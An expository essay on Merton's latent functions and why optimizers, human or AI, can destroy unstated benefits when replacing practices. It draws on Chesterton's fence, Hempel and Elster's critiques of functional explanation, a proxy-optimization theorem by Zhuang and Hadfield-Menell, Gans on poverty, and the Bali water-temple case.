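# Inferring the latent functions of practices before an optimizer replaces them

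## What are latent and unstated functions, and why might an optimizer remove them?

In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1957) used the term "latent function" for a useful consequence of a custom that the people who practice it did not have in mind. One of his examples was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest. The ceremonies do not produce rain, so an observer who judges them only by their stated purpose calls them superstition. But they also bring the scattered members of the group together at intervals for a common activity, which may strengthen their sense of being one people. An observer may find this function by asking what the ceremonies do for the people who hold them.

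The distinction matters to anyone who wants to improve or replace a practice. A practice here is any recurring arrangement of behaviour, rules, records or code, such as a ceremony, a filing routine or an old payroll program. Replacing it means substituting another practice that serves some stated objective better. Someone who judges the Hopi ceremony by the water it yields and replaces it with an irrigation scheme will get more water, but may leave the group without an occasion to assemble, a loss that the water figures would not show.

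### Merton's definitions

Merton's terms depend on the difference between motive and function. A motive is what people have in mind when they act, and a function is an observable result of what they do, whether or not they are aware of it. Merton wrote that the two "vary independently", so we can't tell what a ceremony does just from knowing why people hold it. Frank Elwell, in *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, counts confusing the two among the main difficulties students have with the subject.

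*Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, a collection of passages from the 1968 edition of Merton's main book, defines functions as the observed consequences that help a given system adapt or adjust, and dysfunctions as those that make it adapt or adjust less well. Merton also allowed for consequences that make no difference to the system. A manifest function is one that the participants both intend and recognise, while a latent function is one that they neither intend nor recognise. Because the definition refers to participants, a function can remain latent after a visiting sociologist has discovered and published it, if the people who carry on the practice are still unaware of it.

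A functional alternative is a different arrangement that would serve the same function. If a seasonal market gathered the Hopi just as well, the group could lose the ceremony and still come together. Merton thought the range of workable alternatives was limited, because the parts of a society depend on one another and a substitute has to fit with the rest.

Recognizing latent functions does not require believing that old customs are good. Merton rejected three assumptions that he found among anthropologists: that a custom serves the whole society, that every custom serves some function, and that existing customs are therefore indispensable. A custom can help one group and harm another, so anyone who claims that a custom has a function has to say which group benefits. Merton's own, weaker working assumption was that a custom that persists probably does more good than harm, either for the society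 or for a subgroup powerful enough to keep it in place. A benefit to such a subgroup gives people outside it little reason to protect the custom.

Merton applied the terms together to the American political machine, a city party organisation under a boss. He acknowledged that much of what the machine did was corrupt or illegal, and asked why it lasted. The constitution had spread authority so thinly that often nobody had enough of it to act, and the boss gathered up what Merton called the "scattered fragments of power". The boss's precinct captains helped voters as neighbours with particular troubles. A reformer who removed the machine for its dysfunctions would remove these services too, unless something else supplied them. Merton left open whether the harm outweighed the help, but he warned that reforms which ignore latent functions risk "acute disappointments and boomerang effects".

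### Forgotten functions and functions nobody intended

Merton defines a latent function as a consequence that is neither intended nor recognised, but a consequence can meet one condition without the other. The people who now run a practice may not recognise a consequence that someone intended, or they may recognise one that nobody intended.

| | Recognised now | Not recognised now |
|---|---|---|
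| **Intended** | Manifest function: a school teaches its pupils | Forgotten function: a fence whose purpose nobody remembers |
| **Not intended** | Known side benefit: an army gives poor recruits a way up | Latent function: a rain ceremony holds a scattered group together |

The fence comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces the passage to a chapter of his 1929 book *The Thing*. A reformer sees no use in a fence across a road and proposes to clear it away. A wiser reformer replies, "I certainly won't let you clear it away", and sends him off to think, but may let him destroy it once he can explain its use. Chesterton reasoned that somebody built the fence because they thought it would do some good, and that a person who learns what the builder wanted can judge whether the purpose was bad, has lapsed, or still holds. People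 often cite the passage as though it made Merton's point, but it concerns the purpose the builder intended.

The advice works for forgotten functions because there is an intention to recover. It can fail for latent ones. Suppose a reformer follows Chesterton to the letter with the Hopi ceremony. The reformer asks what it is for, learns that it is for rain, confirms that it brings none, and clears it away with a good conscience. Inquiry into origins has turned up a true answer that has no bearing on the function at stake. (John F. Kennedy's 1945 notebook credits Chesterton with a shorter version, which asks only for the reason why someone put the fence up. That version is even more exposed to this mistake than the original, which asks for the fence's use.)

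Not all writers define "latent" as Merton did. In *A Mertonian Toolkit*, the historian Jerry Muller describes latent functions as consequences that are unintended *or* unrecognised, which covers three of the table's four cells. His example is the upward mobility that the American armed forces offer. Many recruits know that the army may improve their prospects, so by Merton's stricter definition the example belongs with the known side benefits. The strict sense is the more useful one to keep, because looking for a function that some people can describe requires a different search from looking for one that nobody can.

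Even the loose sense of "latent" is too narrow for the problem of replacement, because a function is at risk whenever the instructions omit it, even if people know about it. A clerk may know that a paper form prompts a conversation between two departments, but may never have told the manager who commissions its digital replacement. Everyone in an office may know that newcomers learn who does what at the Monday meeting, but the brief for abolishing meetings may mention only hours saved. Neither function is latent, but both are unstated. An unstated function is any function missing from the objective given to whoever replaces the practice, including latent functions, forgotten ones, and those that some people know but nobody wrote down. Whether a function is unstated depends on the particular objective, so adding the function to the brief makes it stated even though the practice hasn't changed.

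### What an optimizer leaves out

An optimizer is a person, organisation or AI system that searches for the arrangement that scores best on a stated objective. Examples include a consultant who compares warehouse layouts by cost per parcel and a program that ranks videos by expected watch time. Improving an optimizer's search does not automatically improve its objective.

Merton saw the same limit in his own profession. When sociologists ask only whether a new wage scheme has reduced staff turnover or raised output, he wrote, "practical men of affairs" have already set the terms of the appraisal. The sociologists then don't examine what the scheme does to the workers' trade union. His example was the studies at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, where investigators varied the lighting and measured production for about two and a half years. Output rose both in the group with altered lighting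 and in the comparison group, whose lighting stayed the same. The team only later began to record how the experiment itself affected relations among the workers, a variable that their question had left out and that careful measurement had not helped them notice.

A small calculation shows how the omission leads to a bad choice.

| | Score on the stated goal | Unmeasured value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
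| Old practice | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Replacement | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An optimizer compares the existing practice's measured value of 8 with the replacement's 10 and picks the replacement. Total value falls from 13 to 10 because the objective leaves out the 5 that the practice's latent function contributed. This can happen even when the measurements are accurate and no one intends harm.

The replacement gains 2 points on the stated goal, so it is an improvement if the lost function is worth less than 2, or if a functional alternative can supply the missing 5 points while losing fewer than 2 elsewhere. The unmeasured column can also contain harm. If the old practice had an unnoticed dysfunction of 5, its true total would have been 3, and the case for replacing it would have been much stronger than the official scores indicated. These comparisons assume a common scale for adding parcels per hour to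 group cohesion, which real decisions seldom have.

### How stronger optimization can enlarge the loss

A stronger optimizer can do more damage than a weaker one. Suppose a team with a week to spare finds a modest revision that scores 9 and keeps the old practice's 5 points of unmeasured value. The total is 14, an improvement on the old practice. A system that can compare thousands of designs then finds the one that scores 10 but has no unmeasured value. Its total is only 10, which is worse than the old practice.

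Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which this must eventually happen. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility, U, rises with each of them. A constraint function, C, also rises with each attribute, and only states with C at or below zero are possible. This constraint represents shared, limited resources, so at the boundary, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person cannot list everything that matters, so they give a machine a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The machine then changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy.

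Their first theorem is that if such a process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve a mentioned attribute and raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled. Any resources that sustain an unstated function are therefore available to the machine for raising the proxy.

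The second theorem gives the conditions under which gains elsewhere do not make up for an omitted attribute landing on its floor. For any level of utility, however bad, and any proxy that omits at least one attribute, fully optimizing the proxy drives the person's utility down to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

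Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. The figures below satisfy the same constraint and use a floor of zero and a starting point chosen for easy arithmetic.

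| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The optimizer does real good until the middle of the process, and anyone watching the proxy would conclude that the objective was sound. The harm comes in the final stage, when the proxy gains 0.14 while diversity and well-being lose a combined 2 points.

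The theorem has limits. If the floors are high, the loss is bounded, as in the 8-and-10 example, where an optimizer can destroy at most 5 points of unmeasured value. If one attribute always trades for another at a constant rate that leaves the person no worse off, the compactness condition fails and a lopsided world can be as good as a balanced one. The result also describes optimization that never stops, whereas a firm usually replaces its filing system once. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which the conference accepted, raises a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern seems fair, because the theorem shows how an incomplete objective can turn progress into loss, but not how often replacements go wrong in practice.

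Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two ways to avoid the problem. If the machine holds every unmentioned attribute at its current level, and the proxy values the mentioned attributes as the person does, any gain in the proxy is a true gain. The economist Tayfun Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, recommends something similar for institutions such as school admissions. He suggests finding the part that defeats the institution's mission, repairing it, and leaving the rest alone, partly out of respect for the tacit knowledge in long-standing arrangements. People can also keep revising the objective, which works in the model if the machine wastes nothing, if the world changes slowly compared with how fast people react, and if at each step the proxy contains the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most utility. Combining the two methods can even reach the best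 possible state.

Latent functions make both remedies harder to use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that keeping a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. Revision needs somebody who can see what is declining and why. A Hopi elder might value the group's unity above everything else and still not know that the rain ceremony sustains it. The elder would notice the decline in unity late, perhaps years after the irrigation scheme, and might blame something else.

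It is also not enough to write the suspected function into the objective in whatever form is convenient. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give some reward for an instrumental goal, meaning a state worth reaching only because it leads to something else. In its main example, even when this reward is small, the policy with the highest average score stays at the instrumental goal and gives up the real one. Similarly, an objective that rewarded attendance could produce well-attended gatherings that did nothing for the group's unity.

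### Detecting, valuing and deciding

Protecting an unstated function takes three kinds of work, and success at one does not ensure success at the others. One is detection, which means establishing that the practice has the function. By this standard, Merton's account of the Hopi ceremony is a plausible hypothesis that needs further evidence, because he wrote that ceremonials "may" reinforce group identity and relied on other observers. Even a confident guess can be a false alarm, which credits a practice with a function it does not have.

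Valuation means estimating how much the function is worth, and to whom. In the worked example, the answer depends on whether the unmeasured value is 5 or 1, and we can't get that number from a correct description of the function. Merton recognized this limit of his method. He wrote that functional analysis would need a way to assess the net balance of a practice's consequences to be useful in social planning, and he called the problem difficult.

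Deciding whether to keep the practice raises questions that neither detection nor valuation covers: what a functional alternative would cost, what dysfunctions the old practice has, whether anyone could restore it if removing it proved a mistake, and how much deference an old arrangement deserves when there is little evidence. People who agree on all the figures may still disagree about the choice. The voters who got help from the precinct captain and the citizens who paid for the boss's corruption were often different people, and a total of 13 or 10 does not show how the points are divided between them.

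## What does it take to show that a practice has a latent function?

To show that a practice has a latent function, someone has to establish that it causes a benefit, that a particular group receives the benefit, and that the people involved neither intend nor recognise it. The causal part is the hardest. It isn't enough to show that the practice has lasted, or that a group needs what the practice might supply. Functionalists, the social scientists who explained customs by what they contribute to society, often inferred benefits from these facts. Their critics explained why those inferences fail, and the same criticisms apply to anyone who defends a practice against replacement.

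### Merton's three postulates

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski held that every custom, object and belief in a civilisation fulfils some vital function. Views like this rest on the three assumptions that Merton rejected. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) calls them the postulates of functional unity (a custom serves the whole society), functional universality (every custom does something useful) and indispensability (nothing else could serve the same function). Merton thought investigators should find out how closely the parts of a society fit together instead of assuming it.

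Without these postulates, a functional claim needs much more evidence. An investigator who says that a ceremony unites "the society" has to find out whether it unites everyone or only the families that lead it. The ceremony's age does not show that it has a function, since habit and force can also keep a custom going. And even if the group needs to assemble, it may be able to do so without this ceremony.

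### Testing the political machine

Merton's main case was the American political machine, which he thought lasted because it pulled together scattered public powers and gave needy voters personal help. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger, who had spent a year observing New Haven's city hall, doubted both explanations. In *Why Political Machines Have Not Withered Away and Other Revisionist Thoughts* (1972), he asks whether machines ever performed these functions, whether they still do, whether the need for them has shrunk, and whether machine politics appears wherever the need exists.

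On the scattered powers, Wolfinger distinguishes the use of jobs, contracts and favours to reward party work from a centralised party organisation under a boss, though people call both a machine. New Haven had plenty of patronage. A new administration could give its supporters about 75 policy-making posts and about 300 lower-level jobs. But the probate court and the state government had their own jobs and fees to give out, and neither party had a single leader who controlled everything. Boston and New York also had patronage without a citywide boss. Merton therefore explained the survival of patronage by the work of a centralised organisation that many cities with widespread patronage did not have.

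His account also implies that if machines arise to overcome divided authority, they should be most common in cities run by commissions or appointed managers and least common in cities with strong mayors. Wolfinger found no systematic evidence on this, but the figures he had did not fit the prediction. Cities with mayors and cities with managers were equally likely to hire their employees on merit, a rough sign of weak patronage.

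To examine the help given to voters, Wolfinger compared cities with similar needs. In 1960, immigrants and their children made up 44 percent of the population in San Francisco and 33 percent in Los Angeles, compared with 36 percent in Chicago and 14 percent in St. Louis. Machine politics was characteristic of Chicago and St. Louis but almost unknown in California. The help also came with conditions. A local politician in Boston recalled that when a man asked the boss for a job, the boss first had the precinct captain check on him. If the man had not voted in the last election, he got nothing unless he could show he had been too sick to vote.

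These comparisons count against Merton's argument mainly because they are good evidence that a need for help does not by itself produce a machine. They are weaker evidence that the machines gave no help, because Los Angeles may have met the same need in another way or left it unmet. Wolfinger left several possibilities open, including that the machines still helped people but could not keep up with growing demand. A reformer who wanted to break up the Chicago machine would need to know what would happen to poor residents afterwards, and neither Merton's account nor Wolfinger's comparison measures that.

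### Hempel's objection

The philosopher Carl Hempel showed in 1959 why a need cannot prove the presence of the thing that meets it. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, goes through the argument using the heart and the circulation of the blood. Applied to the rain ceremony, it runs:

1. The group is holding together.
2. A group in its circumstances holds together only if its members meet regularly. (This is the necessary condition, n.)
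3. If the group held a rain ceremony (item i), its members would meet regularly.
4. Therefore, the group holds a rain ceremony.

The conclusion does not follow, because a seasonal market could bring the members together just as well. The first two premises support only the weaker conclusion that the members meet regularly, and so that some arrangement brings them together. Cummins points out that we can likewise deduce from circulation only that a body contains something that circulates blood, not that it contains a heart.

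One could make the argument valid by changing the third premise to say that members would meet regularly *only if* the group held the ceremony, but premises of this kind are usually false. Surgeons, for example, have kept patients' blood moving with artificial pumps in place of the heart. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended the stronger premise for actual living systems, and one could also limit it to normal circumstances. Cummins replies that each of a person's kidneys has the function of removing waste from the blood, yet neither is necessary in normal circumstances because the other can do the work, so a part can have a function without being necessary.

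Removing a practice can also fail to reveal its function, as the kidneys show. The blood stays clean after one kidney is removed, so an observer might conclude that the kidney had been doing nothing. Similarly, an office with two informal ways of passing on warnings could drop one, see no harm, and be left without a backup. The lack of harm shows only that the practice was unnecessary under the conditions of the test. The practice may still have been doing something, and dropping the other one too may not be safe.

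Hempel's objection is less of an obstacle to a planner than to a sociologist, because the planner can see that the ceremony takes place and doesn't need to deduce it. But the planner still has to find out whether premise 3 is true, and whether anything else already in place would keep the members meeting.

### Elster's feedback loop and the replies to it

The social theorist Jon Elster asked for more than a benefit. In 1983 he set out five conditions, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote. In slightly plainer words, a function F for a group Z explains a practice X if and only if:

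1. X produces F.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who carry on X do not intend F.
4. The members of Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X produces it.
5. F keeps X going, through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Of these conditions, the fifth is the one functionalists most often assumed without showing. Competition between firms can satisfy it. Suppose a few firms adopt a bookkeeping rule for no particular reason and it lowers their costs. They survive while their rivals close, so the rule becomes common, even if no manager ever noticed what it did. A similar loop could have sustained the rain ceremony if groups that gathered stayed together and could hold the next ceremony, while groups that let it lapse drifted apart. Merton's observation that the ceremony may strengthen the group does not show that this happened. In *Rational choice, functional selection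 and empty black boxes* (2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the empty black box problem, because most functional explanations in social science have no obvious mechanism behind them.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe defended functional explanation in 1968 as an ordinary kind of causal theory. He argued that an effect can feed back to its cause through many processes that researchers can test for. For example, people may reward behaviour whose results they like. Williams, Coskuner, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, a set of seminar papers with an instructor's comments, also quote a practical sign that he suggested. If people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for a practice, and it continues where those reasons do not apply, then some unrecognised consequence is probably sustaining it. This is a useful hint about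 where to look but weak proof, because habit alone would produce much the same pattern.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Elster asked for too much, because we can have good grounds for believing that a benefit explains a practice before we know how it does so. Suppose factories grow when, and only when, larger factories would be cheaper to run. We can then reasonably think that the savings explain the growth, even if we do not know whether managers planned it or competition eliminated the small factories. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about oxygen can have overwhelming evidence that a match lit because somebody struck it. On this view, the evidence comes from comparing cases in which the benefit was available with cases in which it was not.

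Elster replied that such a pattern can have another cause. Severe inequality may both lead subjects to resign themselves to their rulers and make their resignation useful to the rulers, in which case the usefulness doesn't explain the resignation. Comparing enough cases can rule out some of these alternatives, but many practices have only a few close parallels. For those practices, Elster's advice to look for the mechanism seems the better strategy, even if Cohen is right that knowing the mechanism isn't always necessary.

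Cohen agreed that a benefit alone explains nothing. In his example, ten communities are falling apart because they lack a religion, and a prophet visits each of them. Nine turn him away and perish. The tenth adopts his teaching because its members like his looks, and it survives. The tenth community needed a religion, but that need does not explain why it has one.

The origin of that religion hardly matters, though, when deciding whether to replace it. Elster's fifth condition fails in this community, since the benefit did not bring the religion in and may not be what keeps it there. An optimizer that removed the religion as a waste of working hours could still destroy the community. So a practice can have a function worth protecting even when that function does not explain the practice.

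An instructor's comment in Williams and colleagues draws the same distinction. A student had mentioned a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school, and noted that social class might account for the difference. The instructor replied that this was a doubt about whether breakfast has the effect. Whether children eat breakfast *because* it helps them at school is a separate question, the one that worried Elster. A school considering whether to abolish its free breakfast needs to know only whether breakfast helps children at school.

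The third and fourth conditions have also drawn criticism. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call it an "enormous mistake" to require that nobody intends or recognises the benefit. They argue that people are seldom so ignorant of what they regularly do, and that Merton used "latent" for things that were merely unofficial or undisclosed. The machine's politicians knew they were doing favours. The requirement also makes a claim harder to refute, because a participant who denies the benefit seems to confirm that it is hidden. These are good reasons to be suspicious of a function that nobody involved can see, but such functions are still possible. A planner can ask separately whether participants know about a function, because their knowledge affects how to search for it but not how much would be lost by removing it.

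### What a practice does and why it is there

Philosophers define function in two main ways, which correspond to the two questions about breakfast. Cummins defines a function by what a part contributes to a system. A part has the function of doing φ, relative to a given analysis of one of the system's capacities, if the part can do φ and the analysis adequately explains that capacity partly by citing this fact. For example, a worker's function on an assembly line is whatever we have to mention about the worker to explain how the line produces cars.

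Etiological accounts define a thing's function by its causal history. On this view, a thing has a function only if it is there because of what it does, usually because some process of selection favoured earlier things of its kind for doing it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call these proper functions, and they call functions of Cummins's kind role functions. A knife that someone uses to tighten screws has acquired a role function, although screws have nothing to do with why knives exist.

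Cummins's best example for thinking about replacement is an accidental sundial. An ancient building collapses, and a long fragment of stone lodges upright in a mosaic of the zodiac. For centuries the local people tell the time by its shadow. A historian would correctly report that the stone is there by accident and that no one ever meant it to be a clock. If the town then cleared it away as rubble, people would still lose their clock.

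Conversely, a practice may have spread because of a benefit it no longer provides. A monthly meeting that once prevented clashes between departments may do nothing now that everyone shares a calendar. If we define function by history, the meeting still has one, even though abolishing it would do no harm.

A well-known weakness of Cummins's definition is that it seems to allow too many functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt helps to explain how the pipe controls the flow, so it seems to have a function. Cummins replied to such objections that functions depend on which capacity the investigator wants to explain, and that some analyses are too trivial to be worth giving. This leaves a good deal to the investigator's interests. The problem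 is smaller when deciding whether to replace something, because the relevant question is whether anybody would be worse off. If the dirt prevents sewage from flowing back into a house, a plumber should know that before removing it.

Some writers thought that political machines survived because their clubs offered members company and friendship. Wolfinger disagreed, arguing that people also get emotional support from their colleagues at work, but it would not be useful to say that a firm exists because of it. That is a fair point about why firms exist, but a manager who has everyone work from home may still remove a benefit that employees value, even if it is only a by-product of the office.

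The claim that a replacement decision needs is therefore causal and looks forward. For a given group and a given outcome that the group values,

loss from removal = outcome if the practice stays − outcome if it goes, after people have adjusted.

The last words matter because people who lose one arrangement often find another. If the members of a group start meeting at the market once their ceremony ends, the loss may be small. The best evidence for such a claim comes from comparing places where the practice stopped with similar places that kept it, or from an interruption followed by a recovery, as with the water temples of Bali. An investigator can use Cummins's kind of analysis to decide which outcomes to watch, but not to determine the size of the loss by itself, since a part can contribute to a capacity that another part would preserve if the first were removed.

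More modestly, history can change how likely a function is before anyone runs a test. Suppose a reviewer gives a 20 percent chance that the monthly meeting prevents clashes. One department then skips the meeting for a quarter and has more clashes, which is four times as likely if the meeting prevents them as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or a probability of 50 percent. If old records had shown that departments which dropped the meeting soon brought it back, the reviewer might have started at 50 percent, and the same trial would have raised the probability to 80 percent.

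How much weight a practice's history deserves depends on what kept the practice going. The history is stronger evidence of a latent function if the practice beat its rivals by working better than if a conqueror imposed it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note that organisations also adopt procedures because the procedures look respectable to funders and partners. The function of such a procedure may be to impress outsiders rather than to do the job better.

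### Practices that work better than anyone can explain

People can arrive at effective methods without understanding them, and evidence of this is part of the case for giving old practices some credit. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is the preparation of bitter cassava, a root crop that can release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. Boiling alone removes most of the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but can leave enough cyanide to cause harm that takes years to appear. A cook who skipped the long wait would save much work and notice nothing wrong. Henrich concludes that faithful copying protected people when individual reasoning would not have.

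The evidence of what happens when people skip part of the practice is unusually good here. Doctors in Africa, where cassava arrived from the Americas, have linked outbreaks of konzo, a disease that paralyses the legs, to families shortening the processing. The historical part of Henrich's argument is less secure, because nobody observed how the Amazonian method developed, and its inventors may have reasoned about it more than he supposes. The case is also not a pure example of a latent function. People who grow bitter cassava know that the raw root is poisonous and process it partly for that reason, though they may not know which steps prevent the slow poisoning.

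Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tried to observe such a process in the laboratory, in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. They built a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes, and gave each participant five attempts to place the weights so that the wheel would roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The participants worked in 14 chains of five, and each new person saw the last two arrangements that the previous person had tried, along with their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster.

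In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not noticeably speed up improvement. Most of the theories dealt with only one of the two physical effects that mattered, and people who received such a theory explored fewer arrangements and tended to miss the other effect. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on what practitioners say about their own methods.

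François Osiurak and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, partially replicated the experiment but found that understanding did grow as the artefact improved. The original result may therefore depend on the details of the task or on how researchers measure understanding. The wheel task also differs from a rain ceremony, because participants knew that they were supposed to increase speed and saw the speed after every attempt. Speed was a manifest function, and only the physics was obscure. The experiment supports the idea that people can improve a practice towards a visible goal without knowing why it works. It gives much less support to the idea that customs accumulate benefits that nobody is looking for, since people would then have no measured result to help them choose which version to keep.

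### Functional for whom?

Even if an investigator establishes that removing a practice would cause a loss, it still matters who would bear it. The sociologist Herbert Gans made this point by applying Merton's method to poverty, which almost nobody defends. *The Positive Functions of Poverty* (Gans, 1972) lists fifteen functions that poverty performs in American society, mostly for people who are not poor. Poor people do dirty and dangerous work for low wages. They buy stale bread and worn-out cars. They provide work for police officers, social workers and sociologists. Because they have little power, cities can route expressways through their neighbourhoods.

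Gans defines a function as an observed consequence that is positive by the values of the group under analysis. This prevents a benefit to some from being counted as a benefit to all, and it makes the group's own judgement relevant. An outside expert can misjudge what the group values. Gans mentions advocates of racial integration who discovered in the 1960s that a significant part of the black community no longer regarded integration as a benefit.

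Gans goes on to look for functional alternatives to poverty, so the method does not end in a defence of it. Employers could automate some of the dirty work and pay decent wages for the rest. Even the function of giving others somebody to look down on does not require real hardship. Gans suggests that the people at the bottom could receive 75 percent of the median income, instead of 40 percent or less, and still be at the bottom. But most of the important alternatives would take money or power from richer people, and he concludes that poverty persists partly for that reason.

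That conclusion is open to Elster's objection. Gans shows convincingly that many people gain from poverty, but for most of the fifteen functions he does not trace how their gain keeps others poor. He comes closest with farm labour: some Southern states cut off welfare payments in the summer, when farmers needed workers. The mechanism is visible here, but it looks deliberate, so the function is hardly latent.

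For someone deciding whether to abolish a practice, the missing loop matters less than the list of beneficiaries. An optimizer that reduced poverty and ignored all fifteen functions would cause real losses, such as higher restaurant prices and fewer jobs for prison experts. Few people would think these losses a good reason to stop, but the losses would be a reason to expect opposition and perhaps to compensate some of the losers. Gans also warns that if publishing an analysis like his led affluent people to recognise the unintended benefits they get from poverty, many might decide that those benefits ought to be intended.

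## What have failed development and ecological projects revealed?

Some of the unstated functions lost in failed projects were unknown, in that nobody could have described them before the change. Others were ignored. Somebody had described them, or would have if asked, but the people in charge left them out of the objective. Finding an unknown function takes research, while asking people may be enough to find an ignored one. In the best-documented failures, somebody usually knew about at least some of the functions that were lost.

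### Water temples and rice pests in Bali

Rice on the Indonesian island of Bali grows in flooded terraces fed by river canals. Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a subak. Each weir, a low dam that diverts river water into a canal, has a shrine or temple to the Goddess of the Lake and other farming deities. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, describe one weir that waters 350 hectares belonging to ten subaks. Representatives of the ten meet once a year at a regional temple, which is also a place of worship, to agree on a cropping pattern that sets when each block of fields will be wet, planted or fallow.

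The timing of planting matters because rice farmers face two problems that call for opposite solutions. Insects, rats and plant diseases live on growing rice. If a large area lies fallow at the same time, the pests lose their food and shelter and their numbers collapse. If a neighbour's field is still green, they can move there and return later. So farmers control pests best by planting and harvesting together. But rice needs the most water at the start of a cycle, when dry fields have to soak. If everyone plants together, the river may not supply enough for all of them, and those furthest downstream go short.

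In the early 1970s the Indonesian government was short of rice. Advised by consultants from the Asian Development Bank, it brought Bali into the Green Revolution, the international programme of high-yielding crop varieties, chemical fertilisers and pesticides. By 1977 farmers had planted the new rice on 70 percent of the terraces in south-central Bali. The law required them to grow two or three crops a year, so they gave up the temple schedules but kept the ceremonies.

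*The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, a teaching case for university students by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, reports that yields rose sharply at first. An official who judged the policy by its first few harvests would have called it a success. Then district offices began to report "chaos in the water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". Officials tried to solve the problem with new rice varieties. IR-36 resisted the brown planthopper, an insect, but was vulnerable to tungro virus. Its successor, PB 50, resisted the virus but was vulnerable to a fungus. Harvests fell steeply between 1982 and 1985, and pests destroyed almost the whole crop in some areas.

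According to Wei and colleagues, farmers and temple priests argued that the temple system was necessary to share water and control pests, but planners thought the temples were purely religious and took the objections for resistance to modernity. Official reports called the system a "rice cult". *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 *Boston Globe* article, adds that the anthropologist Stephen Lansing tried to explain the temples to the Asian Development Bank, which paid little attention until he returned with an ecologist and a computer model. The temples' role in timing the crops was therefore an ignored function, which the farmers and priests could describe, but not in terms that the planners accepted as evidence.

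### The Lansing-Kremer model

Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a simulation of the 172 subaks that draw on two rivers, the Oos and the Petanu. It works in monthly steps:

1. Rainfall in each of 12 catchment basins determines how much water enters the rivers.
2. Each subak takes water according to its cropping pattern, which leaves less for the subaks below it.
3. Rice grows in the planted fields. Each variety has a maximum yield, a growing time and a sensitivity to pests.
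4. Pests multiply where there is rice to eat and spread to nearby subaks.
5. At harvest, each subak gets the maximum yield minus its losses from water shortage and pests.

The simulation was checked using real rainfall and the subaks' actual schedules. Its predicted yields had a correlation of about 0.90 with actual yields across two harvests in 1989. The next runs held the environment constant and changed only how many subaks planted together.

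| Who plants together | Pests | Water shortage | Predicted harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subak picks its own pattern at random | Medium or high | Medium or high | 4.9 tonnes per hectare |
| Groups of subaks under the same temple | Low | Low or medium | Highest of the three |
| The whole watershed | Low | High | Below the temple groups |

The temple groups do best because they are large enough to starve the pests and small enough to spread out the demand for water. The farmers may not have known all of this. A farmer could see that neighbours who rested their fields together had fewer pests, but could hardly see that the temple groups were close to the best size for a watershed of 172 subaks. Lansing and Miller mention that farmers' beliefs varied much more about other subaks' yields than about their own. So the temples may have had a function within each valley that was known but ignored,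 and another across the watershed that was unknown.

The evidence for the 4.9 figure is weaker than the correlation of 0.90 suggests, because the check used schedules that farmers followed in 1989 and did not cover the random-pattern scenario.

Lansing and Kremer also asked how such an arrangement could arise without a designer. In their simulation, every subak started with a random cropping pattern. At the end of each year, it compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and copied the most successful neighbour's pattern if that neighbour had done better. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settled into stable blocks that resembled the real temple groups. Good harvests spread the patterns that produced them, which is the feedback loop that Elster asked for in functional explanations. The simulation shows only that this loop could have produced the real system. Real subaks,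 unlike the simulated ones, hold long discussions before they choose a schedule.

In *Coordination in irrigation systems*, Janssen (2007) used the original simulation and found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to how the pests behaved and how the farmers made decisions.

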